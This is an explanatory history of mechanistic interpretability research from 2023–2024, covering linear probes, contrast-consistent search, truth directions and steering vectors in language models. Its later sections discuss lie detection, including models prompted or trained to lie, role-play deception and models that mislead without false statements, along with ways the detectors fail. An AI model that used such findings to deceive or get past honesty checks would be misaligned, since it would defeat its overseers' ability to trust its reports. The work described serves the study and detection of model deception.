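# How refusal, sycophancy and deception became targets of mechanistic interpretability, 2023–2024

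## What interpretability researchers studied before 2023, and the basic tools

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains what a neural network does by examining the computations inside it. A neural network is a large collection of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the network performs some task well. Developers choose the task and the procedure, but they do not write the resulting algorithm, and nobody can tell what it is just by looking at the weights. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace attempts to look inside neural networks back to the 1980s in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, although the term "mechanistic interpretability" and the community that uses it are much younger.

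Until 2022 the best-known results in interpretability concerned small mechanisms, such as neurons that respond to curves or components that copy repeated text. In 2023 and 2024 researchers turned to how models refuse requests, flatter users and lie, all behaviours that directly affect safety. Both kinds of work rely on the same few ideas about how a language model computes.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

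A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Most current models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. The model converts each token into a list of numbers, and every layer then adds updates to that list. Attention heads compute updates that move information between token positions, so the numbers at the end of a sentence can depend on a name near its start. Multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, compute updates from the numbers at each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final position's list into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher score means a more probable next token. The numbers the model computes along the way are its activations.

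The running list at each position is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describe it as a communication channel: the stream does no processing of its own, and layers influence one another only through what they add to it. If we leave out a rescaling step, the stream after layer n is

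h(n) = h(0) + [a(1) + m(1)] + [a(2) + m(2)] + … + [a(n) + m(n)]

where h(0) is the token's initial list and a(k) and m(k) are the outputs of the attention heads and the MLP in layer k. It is a plain sum, and that is very convenient. A researcher can ask how much any one component contributed, or can add a further term by hand and watch what the later layers do with it.

### Concepts as directions

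The stream holds hundreds of numbers per token in a small model and can hold tens of thousands in a large one. Each number may not have its own meaning, because individual units in a network often respond to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Single coordinates of the residual stream are even less likely to have a meaning of their own since, as Elhage and colleagues point out, rotating the whole space along with the weights that connect to it would not change the model's behavior.

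Researchers therefore look for directions, which are weighted combinations of many coordinates. The linear representation hypothesis holds that models represent concepts as directions in activation space, and that the further an activation extends along a direction, the more strongly the concept is present. The idea predates transformers. In 2013, researchers studying word vectors found that subtracting the vector for "women" from the one for "men" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king". *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) uses this example to introduce the hypothesis.

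The linear representation hypothesis has a strong version, that every concept has its own direction, and a weak version, that some do. Barez and colleagues find good support for the weak version and substantial evidence against the strong one, including features that interact nonlinearly or spread across several subspaces. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the name covers a family of hypotheses that differ over which representations count as the same. The weak version was enough for the safety work of 2023 and 2024, but researchers relying on it had to show separately for each behaviour that a useful direction existed.

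### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose each of a model's activations has only two numbers, and a researcher wants to find a direction that represents flattery. She runs four answers through the model and records one activation for each. The two flattering answers give (3, 5) and (5, 5), and the two candid ones give (0, 2) and (2, 0).

The flattering activations average (4, 5) and the candid ones average (1, 1). Subtracting the second average from the first gives the difference in means, (3, 4). This vector has length 5, because 3² + 4² = 25. Dividing it by 5 gives a direction of length one, (0.6, 0.8).

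A fifth answer, of unknown type, has activation (2, 6). Its projection onto the direction is 2 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.8 = 6.0. The flattering answers project to 5.8 and 7.0, and the candid ones to 1.6 and 1.2. The midpoint between the two class averages is 3.9, so the fifth answer is classified as flattering.

So far the researcher has only read the activation. A linear probe also reads activations through a weighted sum, except that a classifier usually learns the weights from labelled examples. She could instead change the activation while the model is running and let the later layers continue from the altered value:

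| What the researcher does to (2, 6) | New activation | Score along the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (2, 6) | 6.0 |
| Adds the difference in means | (5, 10) | 11.0 |
| Subtracts the difference in means | (−1, 2) | 1.0 |
| Removes the direction | (−1.6, 1.2) | 0 |

Adding or subtracting a vector shifts every activation by the same amount, here 5. A vector used this way is called a steering vector. Removal subtracts only as much of the direction as the activation contains, here 6.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.6, 4.8), so every activation ends up with a component of zero along the direction. The candid answers average 1.4, so removal produces a value that neither class of answer had.

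### Reading a direction and intervening on it

A high score shows that the activations contain information about flattery or something correlated with it. If the flattering answers in the example also had more exclamation marks, (3, 4) might be a direction for punctuation instead of flattery.

Even a probe that measures the right thing does not show whether the model uses it. Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) made this the central objection to probing, which language researchers had used widely since the mid-2010s. In an experiment he describes, he and two colleagues trained models on data where a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still detect the property. Other studies in his review found that probes can decode a good deal of information even from networks with random weights. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*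 (2025) concludes that probes should only generate hypotheses, which causal experiments must then test. The paper adds that activations have so many dimensions that a probe can easily pick up a chance correlation.

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) sorts experiments by what they can establish. Predicting a concept from a model's activations shows a correlation, but causal evidence requires intervening on the activity. If boosting or suppressing the activity changes the behaviour, the activity has a causal effect. If the behaviour fails once the activity is removed, the activity was necessary. To show sufficiency, researchers must remove the concept altogether, restore only that activity and see the behaviour return. Most of the paper's own experiments test for correlation or boost or suppress activity, so necessity and sufficiency are less well tested.

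Activation patching is a more targeted intervention. Researchers save an activation from a run on one prompt, such as "The Louvre is in", and paste it into a run on a closely matched one, such as "The Colosseum is in". If the answer shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", the pasted activation carries information that separates the two prompts, as *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains.

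### Curves, repeated text and indirect objects

In 2020, Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, set out a research programme that began with InceptionV1, a network that sorts images into categories. They argued that some of its neurons detect curves, each at its own orientation, and gave seven lines of evidence. For the follow-up article *Curve Detectors*, one author sorted more than 800 images by hand to compare his labels with one neuron's activations, and the team drew artificial curves to vary orientation and radius one at a time. *Curve Circuits* (2021) then applied a test stricter than most later explanations of any behaviour have passed. It rebuilt the detectors from scratch with hand-set weights, and the artificial neurons responded to test curves much as the original ones did.

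An important early finding in language models was the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues identified in two-layer transformers without MLPs. If token B followed token A earlier in the text, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict B when A appears again. This takes two attention heads. One adds information to each token about the token before it, and the other uses that information to find what followed A last time and raise its score. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) examined whether induction heads explain most of a model's ability to predict better as a text goes on. They analysed 34 transformers and disabled attention heads more than 50,000 times. They rated their evidence for this claim as strong and causal in small attention-only models, but medium and correlational in large models.

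In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, a model trained on ordinary text, identifies the indirect object of a sentence. OpenAI had released the model in 2019, and it has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. The correct next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary", the indirect object. The model scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences. The team traced this behavior to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, some steer attention away from "John", and some copy the remaining name to the output.

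To check the circuit, they replaced the output of every head outside it with an average value, and the circuit kept 87% of the full model's margin between the two names. Other checks went less well. Disabling the main name-copying heads reduced the margin by only 5%, because backup heads copied the name instead. A search also found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, by up to 87% of the original margin. The best-documented language circuit of the period therefore explained most of the behaviour well but had known gaps.

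Researchers openly explained why they chose such modest targets. Curves are easy to draw artificially, and the neurons that detect them are close enough to the input that every connection can be traced back. Elhage and colleagues started with the simplest possible transformers because modern ones were too complicated. Wang and colleagues wanted a task that is meaningful in English and that a short algorithm can solve. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still uses the task, adds that its single-token answers are easy to score and that its sentence templates vary in controlled ways. Patching activations also requires control over how the model is run, so researchers outside the large companies needed models with public weights, preferably small ones.

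Safety was already a motive for interpretability research before 2023, although researchers still chose which behaviours to study for convenience. Both Anthropic papers open by presenting reverse engineering as a way to address the safety problems of language models.

### Refusal, sycophancy, honesty and deception

The behaviours that researchers began to study from 2023 have few of those conveniences. A refusal or a lie spans many tokens, and someone has to judge whether it occurred. Barez and colleagues note that most circuit-finding methods still explain the choice of one specific token. A difference in means needs only two sets of examples and a place in the model to compare them.

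Refusal means declining to do what a user asks, usually because the request is harmful. Sycophancy means telling users what they seem to want to hear even when that makes the answer less accurate or consistent, for instance by dropping a correct answer as soon as the user objects.

Zou and colleagues call a model truthful if it avoids asserting falsehoods, and honest if it asserts what it believes, where "belief" means what the model internally represents as true. A model that has learned the wrong date for a battle and reports that date is honest but not truthful. If it represents the right date and gives another, it is lying. Deception includes lying and any other way of leading someone to a false belief, such as a careful choice of true statements. This breadth makes deception harder to test, so experimenters often study something narrower, such as false answers that a model has been told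 to give.

A base model has learned only to predict text, but predicting text well requires some grasp of what is true. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a study that applied linear probes to snapshots of models in training and found that concepts related to trustworthiness become separable early in pre-training, well before any chat training. A base model can therefore represent truth and produce truthful or untruthful output. Honesty is harder to attribute to a base model because it continues whatever text it receives, and when that text is a liar's speech, a false sentence is a good prediction.

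A base model can write both refusals and flattery when the context calls for them, because its training text contains both. A consistent policy of refusing harmful requests, however, normally comes from chat training, which teaches a model to answer as one assistant. A steady tendency to side with the user likewise depends on there being a user, and training on human ratings may strengthen it if raters like being agreed with. Zou and colleagues studied processes such as lying in chat models because instruction training gives rise to many such functions. Sleeper agents are a special case because researchers deliberately train in the hidden behaviour. For the other behaviours, a direction found in a chat model may partly predate chat training, and researchers can tell only by comparing the chat model with the base model.

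## Probes that tell true statements from false ones

Truth was an early target as interpretability turned towards safety-relevant behaviour, partly because it was easy to study. Researchers can write thousands of short statements, check whether they are true, and run the experiment on a base model. If a truth direction showed what a model represents as true regardless of what the model writes, people could also use it to catch lies by comparing the two.

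A model can make a false statement without lying. If it misdates a battle, for example, it may simply have learned the wrong date. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a strict definition, counting a reply as a lie only if someone told the model to deceive and it then got wrong a statement that it otherwise gets right. Almost none of the early experiments on truth probes met this standard. In most of them, researchers fed a model prewritten statements and tested whether its activations revealed which ones were true.

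### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method for reading a model's knowledge without relying on its answers or on human labels. A model that imitates human text may repeat common misconceptions, and a model trained on human ratings may learn to write falsehoods that raters cannot spot, in which case labels from the same raters would not help. CCS relies instead on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

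The method starts from yes-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?". Each question becomes a contrast pair, with one text x⁺ that ends in "Yes" and another text x⁻ that ends in "No". The model processes both, and the researchers record an activation for each. The two texts differ in their last word and in which of them is true. To remove the first difference, the researchers subtract the average activation of all "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. A linear probe then turns each activation into a number p between 0 and 1, which is meant to be the probability that the text is true. Training adjusts the probe to make the sum of two terms as small as possible, averaged over all pairs:

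consistency = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence = (the smaller of p(x⁺) and p(x⁻))²

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always giving 0.5, so the confidence term adds a penalty unless at least one probability is close to 0.

| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency | Confidence | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
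| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neither formula includes the right answer, which is why CCS needs no labels and why the last two rows have the same sum. The probe sorts questions into two groups, but training doesn't show which group is "yes". Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities and kept the better one, so a CCS probe cannot score below 50%.

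"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe without labels, on six models and ten datasets, including film reviews, topic classification and common-sense questions. The averages exclude one model because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. Across the other five, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. The models' own answers, given without any worked examples, averaged 62.8%, or 67.2% after a correction that balanced the two possible answers. Logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear probe with labels, reached 83.7%, so the activations held much information that CCS did not recover. Compared with the corrected answers, CCS raised T5's accuracy from 58.8% to 71.5% but lowered RoBERTa's from 64.3% to 62.1%. CCS reached 61.7% on GPT-J, the only one of the six with the same basic design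 as the GPT and Llama models.

In the experiment closest to lie detection, Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before each test question, hoping the models would imitate the errors. Most models did not, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggests that the model has knowledge it does not express, but the unfamiliar format may instead have caused the drop, since a footnote reports that correctly answered examples had a similar effect. Burns and colleagues also note that they never tested CCS on a model that was actively lying.

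### What the search finds

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy CCS's two conditions. The argument for CCS is that few features other than truth do. For example, a probe could give p(x⁺) = 1 and p(x⁻) = 0 if a question contains the letter z, and the reverse if it does not. Every pair then falls in one of the last two rows of the table and the loss is zero, but the probe's "answers" only indicate whether the question contains a z. The proof shows that a low loss is no evidence that the probe has found knowledge, although it does not show that a linear probe can express every such property or that training would arrive at it. What the probe learns depends on which features stand out in the activations.

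The team then tested this on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. CCS had classified the reviews well without these words, but adding them reduced its accuracy to chance, and many of the probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt gave the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of whether the review was positive. Farquhar and colleagues concede that these probes may have detected only whether two words in the prompt matched. In a third version, Alice never stated a view on the text being classified, but earlier examples showed her answering wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes learned her answers, while two simpler unsupervised methods mostly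 gave the correct ones.

Logistic regression trained on labels worked well in all of these experiments, so the activations still contained the right answer. The unsupervised search had found a more prominent feature instead.

The consistency condition may not contribute much. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which data vary most and does not use the condition. In Burns and colleagues' results, PCA on the differences within contrast pairs averaged 70.1%, only about a point below CCS. They took this as a sign that truth is a salient feature. After the banana experiment, it is more plausible that both methods find whatever difference the contrast pairs make stand out.

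Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, had already seen CCS fail without any added distraction. They trained it on Meta's LLaMA 30b, using simple statements paired with their negations. The loss came close to zero, but accuracy stayed between 50% and 57%. In two of the three layers they report, the probe gave affirmative statements an average probability of at least 0.97 and negated statements 0.04 or less. It had learned to detect negation, which subtracting the averages should have prevented. Their pairs were much simpler than the long prompts of Burns and colleagues, so this is not a direct replication. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), which looks for a better normalisation, describes the general problem. Subtracting averages removes the most salient difference within the pairs, but the next most salient one may not be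 knowledge either.

### Training on labelled statements

The alternative is to train a probe on statements labelled true or false, as Azaria and Mitchell (2023) did in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, first released in April 2023. They illustrated why predicting text requires some representation of what is true. A text that claims the sun orbits the Earth is more likely to go on to mention a misconception than a text that says the Earth orbits the sun. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, showed how such a representation could develop in a one-layer transformer. They trained it on data in which true statements tend to appear with other true ones and false with false. The network first memorised individual facts and then, much more slowly, came to separate true from false along a direction in its internal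 representations, which improved its predictions.

Azaria and Mitchell collected 6,084 true and false statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For most topics, they generated the statements from tables, pairing an item with one of its own properties, such as hydrogen with its atomic number, to make a true statement, and with a property from another row to make a false one. Their classifier was a neural network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. Because it was not linear, its success did not by itself show that truth corresponds to a direction in the model's activations. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not succeed just by learning about a particular topic, such as cities.

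The classifier's accuracy averaged 71% in the best layer of Meta's OPT-6.7b and 83% in the best layer of Llama 2 7B. In that Llama layer, it ranged from 69% on chemical elements to 92% on cities. Asking OPT directly, with a few labelled examples in the prompt, gave about 54% accuracy. The classifier also scored about 54% using activations from BERT, an older and smaller language model, which suggests that the wording of the statements did not reveal which were true.

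Despite its title, this study includes no case of a model lying. The closest it comes is a set of 245 statements that OPT generated as continuations of true sentences. The classifier was only 56% to 64% accurate on these, depending on the layer, and labelled about 70% of them as true. With a stricter cut-off, chosen on part of the data, accuracy at the best layer reached 71%. The experiment does not show whether OPT represented its own errors as false.

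Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the classifier for LLaMA 30b, with similar success on the original statements, and then tested it on negations such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The results were very poor:

| Test statements | Original | Negated | Negated, after broader training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

The ranges cover three layers. Accuracy was still not far above chance after the broader training, which included the affirmative versions of the test statements and negated statements from the other topic. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the classifiers had learned some feature that accompanies truth in the training data but not in other data.

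They expect more labels to solve only part of the problem. Researchers can label only statements whose truth people agree on, and those also tend to be widely believed, easy to verify online and socially acceptable to assert. A probe could get excellent scores by detecting any of these properties instead of truth. They also object, much as Belinkov does, that a model may not use the information a probe finds. Someone could forecast the stock market well by betting against an uncle whose tips are always wrong, but those forecasts would not be the uncle's beliefs, because he does not act on them. On this view, a pattern of activations counts as a belief only if the model uses it.

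### Transfer and intervention

Both objections shaped the next study, *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023). It used three sizes of Llama 2 and statements simple enough that the models very probably knew whether they were true, such as "The city of Baghdad is in China" and "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". Marks and Tegmark added negated versions and statements joined by "and" or "or". To check whether the probes were only measuring how probable a text is, they also built a control dataset of ordinary text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word.

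Marks and Tegmark first used activation patching to decide where to train their probes. They gave the model one prompt ending with the claim that Toronto is in Canada and another ending with the same claim about Chicago, and the model had to continue each with "TRUE" or "FALSE". Copying activations from the true run into the false one changed the answer when done at the city's name or at the very end of the prompt, as expected, but also when done at the end of the statement, around the full stop. They took this last location to be where the model represents whether the whole statement is true, and trained their probes there.

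Probes transferred better in larger models. In Llama 2 13B and 70B, probes trained only on number comparisons correctly classified more than 95% of statements about the meanings of Spanish words. Training on statements together with their opposites also helped. In the 13B model, for instance, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated into true and false along opposite directions, and the two directions lined up only in the 70B model. Probes trained on likely and unlikely text did badly overall, and worse than chance where truth and probability diverge. For example, Llama gives France the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in", although this would make the sentence false. These results answer the simplest version of the negation objection and rule out plain text probability as an explanation of the classification results.

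The study also argued for using the difference in means instead of logistic regression. Suppose that activations have two coordinates, with false statements at (−3, −3), (0, 0) and (3, 3) and true statements at (−1, −3), (2, 0) and (5, 3). Making a statement true always adds (2, 0), and the rest of the variation comes from some other feature. The difference in means is (2, 0). The best separating direction is (1, −1), because the first coordinate minus the second is 0 for every false statement and 2 for every true one. Logistic regression moves towards this second direction, which is excellent for classifying statements but is the wrong vector to add for turning a false statement into a true one.

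Marks and Tegmark tested this by adding or subtracting each probe's direction at the end of a statement about a Spanish word, then checking whether the model labelled the statement "TRUE" or "FALSE". In their measure, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model labelled a false statement "TRUE" as confidently as it would a true one, or the reverse.

| Training data and probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
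|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and negations, difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and negations, logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations, CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Likely and unlikely text, difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The first row is good evidence that the model uses the direction, at least when labeling statements. But in the last row, a direction for likely text also had a large effect, even though it classifies truth poorly. Marks and Tegmark suggest this is because truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 among the Spanish test statements, so the experiment can hardly distinguish them. They also accept that their simple statements cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed". Changing how a model labels a given statement is also different from making its own answers more truthful, which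 was the aim of inference-time intervention, a steering method from the same year.

### A second direction explains the negation failure

Marks and Tegmark showed that training on negations helps, but not why. There might be one truth direction, or one for each kind of sentence. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found that two directions account for most of the pattern. They approximate the activation for a statement as

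activation ≈ topic average + t · G + t · s · P

where t is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and s is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. G is a general truth direction. P is a second direction that points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

For affirmative statements, the average true activation minus the average false one is 2(G + P). For negated statements, it is 2(G − P). A probe trained only on affirmative statements therefore finds G + P. How well it separates negated statements depends on the dot product of (G + P) and (G − P), which is the squared length of G minus the squared length of P. If G and P are equally long, the probe cannot separate true negated statements from false ones, and if P is longer, it ranks the false ones above the true ones. That would explain accuracies as low as 37%, although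 the classifiers Levinstein and Herrmann tested were not linear. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels P and leaves G.

In Llama 3 8B, the general direction separated true from false statements of both kinds with an AUROC of 98%. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 50%. The team found a similar pair of directions in chat models from the Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral families, and in the base version of Llama 3 8B, so the structure does not depend on chat training. They do not claim that these two directions are the only ones. When they removed both from the training data, a new probe trained on statements with "and" could still generalise to "and" and "or" statements on other topics.

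"Truth is Universal" introduced a detector built from a general truth direction and a separate direction for negation, and compared it with earlier methods. One test used replies that Llama 3 8B wrote while playing a role, such as an estate agent who knows a house has termites but tells the buyer there are no bugs.

| Method | Statements on unseen topics | Role-play replies |
|---|---|---|
| Bürger and colleagues' detector | 93.9% | 93.8% |
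| Difference in means | 92.2% | 90.5% |
| Logistic regression | 94.6% | 79% |
| CCS | 84.8% | 73% |

All the training data were simple statements of fact, which makes the results in the second column impressive. CCS does quite well on the first test, perhaps because truth was prominent in these pairs. But the role-play test was small. Of the model's 208 replies, the accuracy figures cover only the 49 clear lies and 55 clear truths, which leaves out half of the replies, including all the ambiguous ones. Each scenario also came in one version with a motive to lie and one without, so clues in the prompt might have helped a detector.

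### Truth or recall of facts

By 2024 the negation problem had a convincing explanation, and researchers turned to what the general direction measures. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that activations mainly show whether a model is recalling something it learned. Training text often mentions Barack Obama together with Chicago. That association helps a model produce the correct statement that he studied there, but it can also lead to the false statement that he was born there. If the same process produces both statements, the activations may look the same.

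The researchers had Llama 3 8B complete 12,293 factual prompts and sorted the wrong answers by cause. For each wrong answer, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the last token and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they classed the error as associated. They found 1,406 associated errors, such as the claim that Obama was born in Chicago, and 7,381 unassociated errors, which are closer to guesses. Probes separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 91% to 93%, but the figure was only 58% to 69% for associated errors. The sorting partly produces this result, because it selects errors that behave like recall. However, the two kinds of error also differed in ways that the sorting did not use. For example, disrupting the activations at the subject's name affected associated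 errors much as it affected correct answers.

This is a serious problem for using probes to catch mistakes, but it matters less for catching lies. A model that has wrongly linked Obama's birth to Chicago may well represent the false statement as true, and a probe for what the model represents as true should then accept it. The finding also fits with the earlier successes. Marks and Tegmark used false statements that a model would easily recognise as false, so a direction for "agrees with what the model recalls" would have passed most of their tests. Such a direction would have to take account of "not", which rules out a mere association between two words, but it still would not represent truth itself.

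Other recent work disagrees about how far truth probes generalise. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that they generalise well, and that simple probes trained on labelled data are enough where a model represents truth distinctly. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested 16 models and found that common probing methods gave no reliable direction that transferred between settings, and sometimes did worse than asking the model directly. They also found that models do not encode truth and falsehood symmetrically in their activations, and that they have a third signal for statements that are neither. Every method described above sorts statements into two classes, so it would assign a statement of the third kind to one of them more or less arbitrarily.

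### From false statements to lies

Using a truth probe as a lie detector also assumes that the probe tracks what the model represents as true even when the model says something else. This assumption may not hold in role-play. A model playing a conspiracy theorist writes falsehoods that the character believes, which is the problem Farquhar and colleagues raised with Alice. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin, Bürger and colleagues collected 8,916 replies from three models playing such characters and tested eight earlier probes. Many of the probes failed to flag the falsehoods, especially when the true and false answers came from the same character prompt. This supports the worry that some earlier detectors had benefited from differences between prompts.

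Establishing what a model believes is also hard. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) elicits a model's belief separately and checks that the belief is consistent across related questions before counting a contradictory answer as a lie. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs and verified those beliefs in the models' written reasoning. Detectors based on activations or output probabilities worked better on more capable models when a prompt had told the model to lie, but all of them did much worse on the 13 trained models. A method based on the written reasoning kept a balanced accuracy of 82%, though part of its advantage came from Cooney's selection of beliefs that showed up in that reasoning.

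Even a perfect detector of falsehoods would miss some deception. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) showed that some models can reliably mislead without saying anything false.

A simpler alternative to probing is to ask a model whether its own statements are truthful. Anthropic found that this gave an average AUROC of 82%, even though the test included lies that the model had been trained to tell. The best technique it tried, which asked the same question of a model with extra honesty training, reached 88%.

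## Steering a model by adding a vector to its activations

Steering changes a model's activations by adding a vector, whereas truth probes only read them. Before 2023, researchers usually had to compute each vector by optimisation. During 2023 they found that subtracting one set of activations from another often produced a vector that worked, which made steering easy to try on almost any behaviour.

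### Searching for vectors in GPT-2 and an Othello model

In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) tested whether adding a vector to the activations of the smallest GPT-2, which has 117 million weights, could make it write a particular sentence without changing those weights. For each target sentence, they started with a random vector and adjusted it repeatedly to make the sentence more probable. With vectors added in the middle layers, the model reproduced the sentences almost perfectly, scoring above 99 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlap in wording. It scored 34 with vectors added at the input and 7 with vectors added just before the output.

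The team then used these vectors to change the sentiment of reviews. They found a vector for each of 100 positive and 100 negative sentences, subtracted one average from the other, and added a multiple of the difference to the vector for a new sentence. At 1.5 times the difference, "the desserts were very bland" became "the desserts were very tasty". Steering in the opposite direction at the same strength turned praise for a taste into repetitive text about bitterness. Stronger steering also tends to damage the text in later methods.

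*Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a different kind of edit, made to a transformer that had learned to predict legal moves in Othello from lists of moves alone. The model's activations represented the state of the board, and when the researchers altered them to flip a piece, the model predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. These edits needed optimisation at one layer after another, because the best probes were nonlinear. In 2023, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that linear probes also work if they separate the current player's pieces from the opponent's, instead of black from white. Simple vector arithmetic was then enough to control the model's moves.

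### The maze agent

In March 2023, Turner, Mini and colleagues applied subtraction to the activations of a network that moves a mouse through a maze (*Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*). The network has 3.5 million weights and takes an image of the maze as input. During training the cheese was in the top-right region, and the trained mouse sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the top right.

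Alex Turner took the idea for the experiment from earlier research on "truth vectors". The team ran the network on two images of the same maze, one with cheese and one without, and subtracted the activations without cheese from those with it. If the activations were (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without it, the "cheese vector" would be (1, 1). The real vector had 32,768 numbers. The team computed it with the mouse at its starting square, then subtracted it from the activations about halfway through the network wherever the mouse went. The mouse ignored the cheese most of the time. Using random numbers of a similar size instead made its movements incoherent, so the effect depended on the vector's direction.

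Some of the team's own results suggest that subtracting the vector mainly stopped the network from detecting the cheese, though the team described it as changing the network's goals. Adding the vector did little, as one would expect if the network could already detect the cheese. A vector from one maze usually had no effect in another unless the cheese was in about the same place. But subtracting the vector did not always have the same effect as removing the cheese.

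The researchers also found eleven channels, each a grid of activations, whose positive values tracked the cheese's location. Setting a single activation in one of these channels to a large positive number often drew the mouse to the corresponding place in the maze, most reliably in the upper right. To test whether the channels carried only the cheese's location, the team replaced their values with values from a different maze. This changed the probabilities of the mouse's moves by 0.88% on average if the cheese was in the same place in both mazes and by 1.26% if it was not, a smaller difference than Turner had expected. A reader asked why the team called one of these channels part of the mouse's motivation when it might only record where the cheese is.

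On 31 March, Turner presented a second vector, which attracted the mouse to the top-right corner and could be combined with the cheese vector. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) published a paper on the maze network in October, with the same title as the March post.

The team had safety in mind, although making a mouse ignore cheese has no direct bearing on it. In the March post, they conjectured that a "niceness vector", computed from prompts that invite nice and not-nice replies, might change how a language model behaves without retraining. They raised the possibility of subtracting deception in the same way, then added, "Probably not. But maybe." Early in the project, Turner gave a 60% chance that such edits could quickly remove or modify a language model's values. He lowered this to 35% after some other vectors failed in the maze, then raised it to 65% after further results.

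### Activation addition in GPT-2-XL

Several members of the maze team published their first results on a language model in May 2023. They used GPT-2-XL, a base model with 1.5 billion weights. The paper, *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023), followed in August and calls the method activation addition. It has five steps:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in the property of interest, such as "Love" and "Hate", and pad the shorter one so that both have the same number of tokens.
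2. Run the model on each prompt and record the residual stream just before a chosen layer.
3. Subtract the second set of activations from the first, token by token.
4. Multiply the result by a coefficient that sets the strength.
5. Run the model on the user's prompt, add the result at a chosen position just before the same layer, and let the later layers continue.

In symbols, the altered activations at layer l are

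h′(l) = h(l) + c · [h₊(l) − h₋(l)]

where h(l) comes from the user's prompt, h₊(l) and h₋(l) come from the two chosen prompts, and c is the coefficient. The team usually added the vectors at the start of the user's prompt. With "Love" minus "Hate", GPT-2-XL continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

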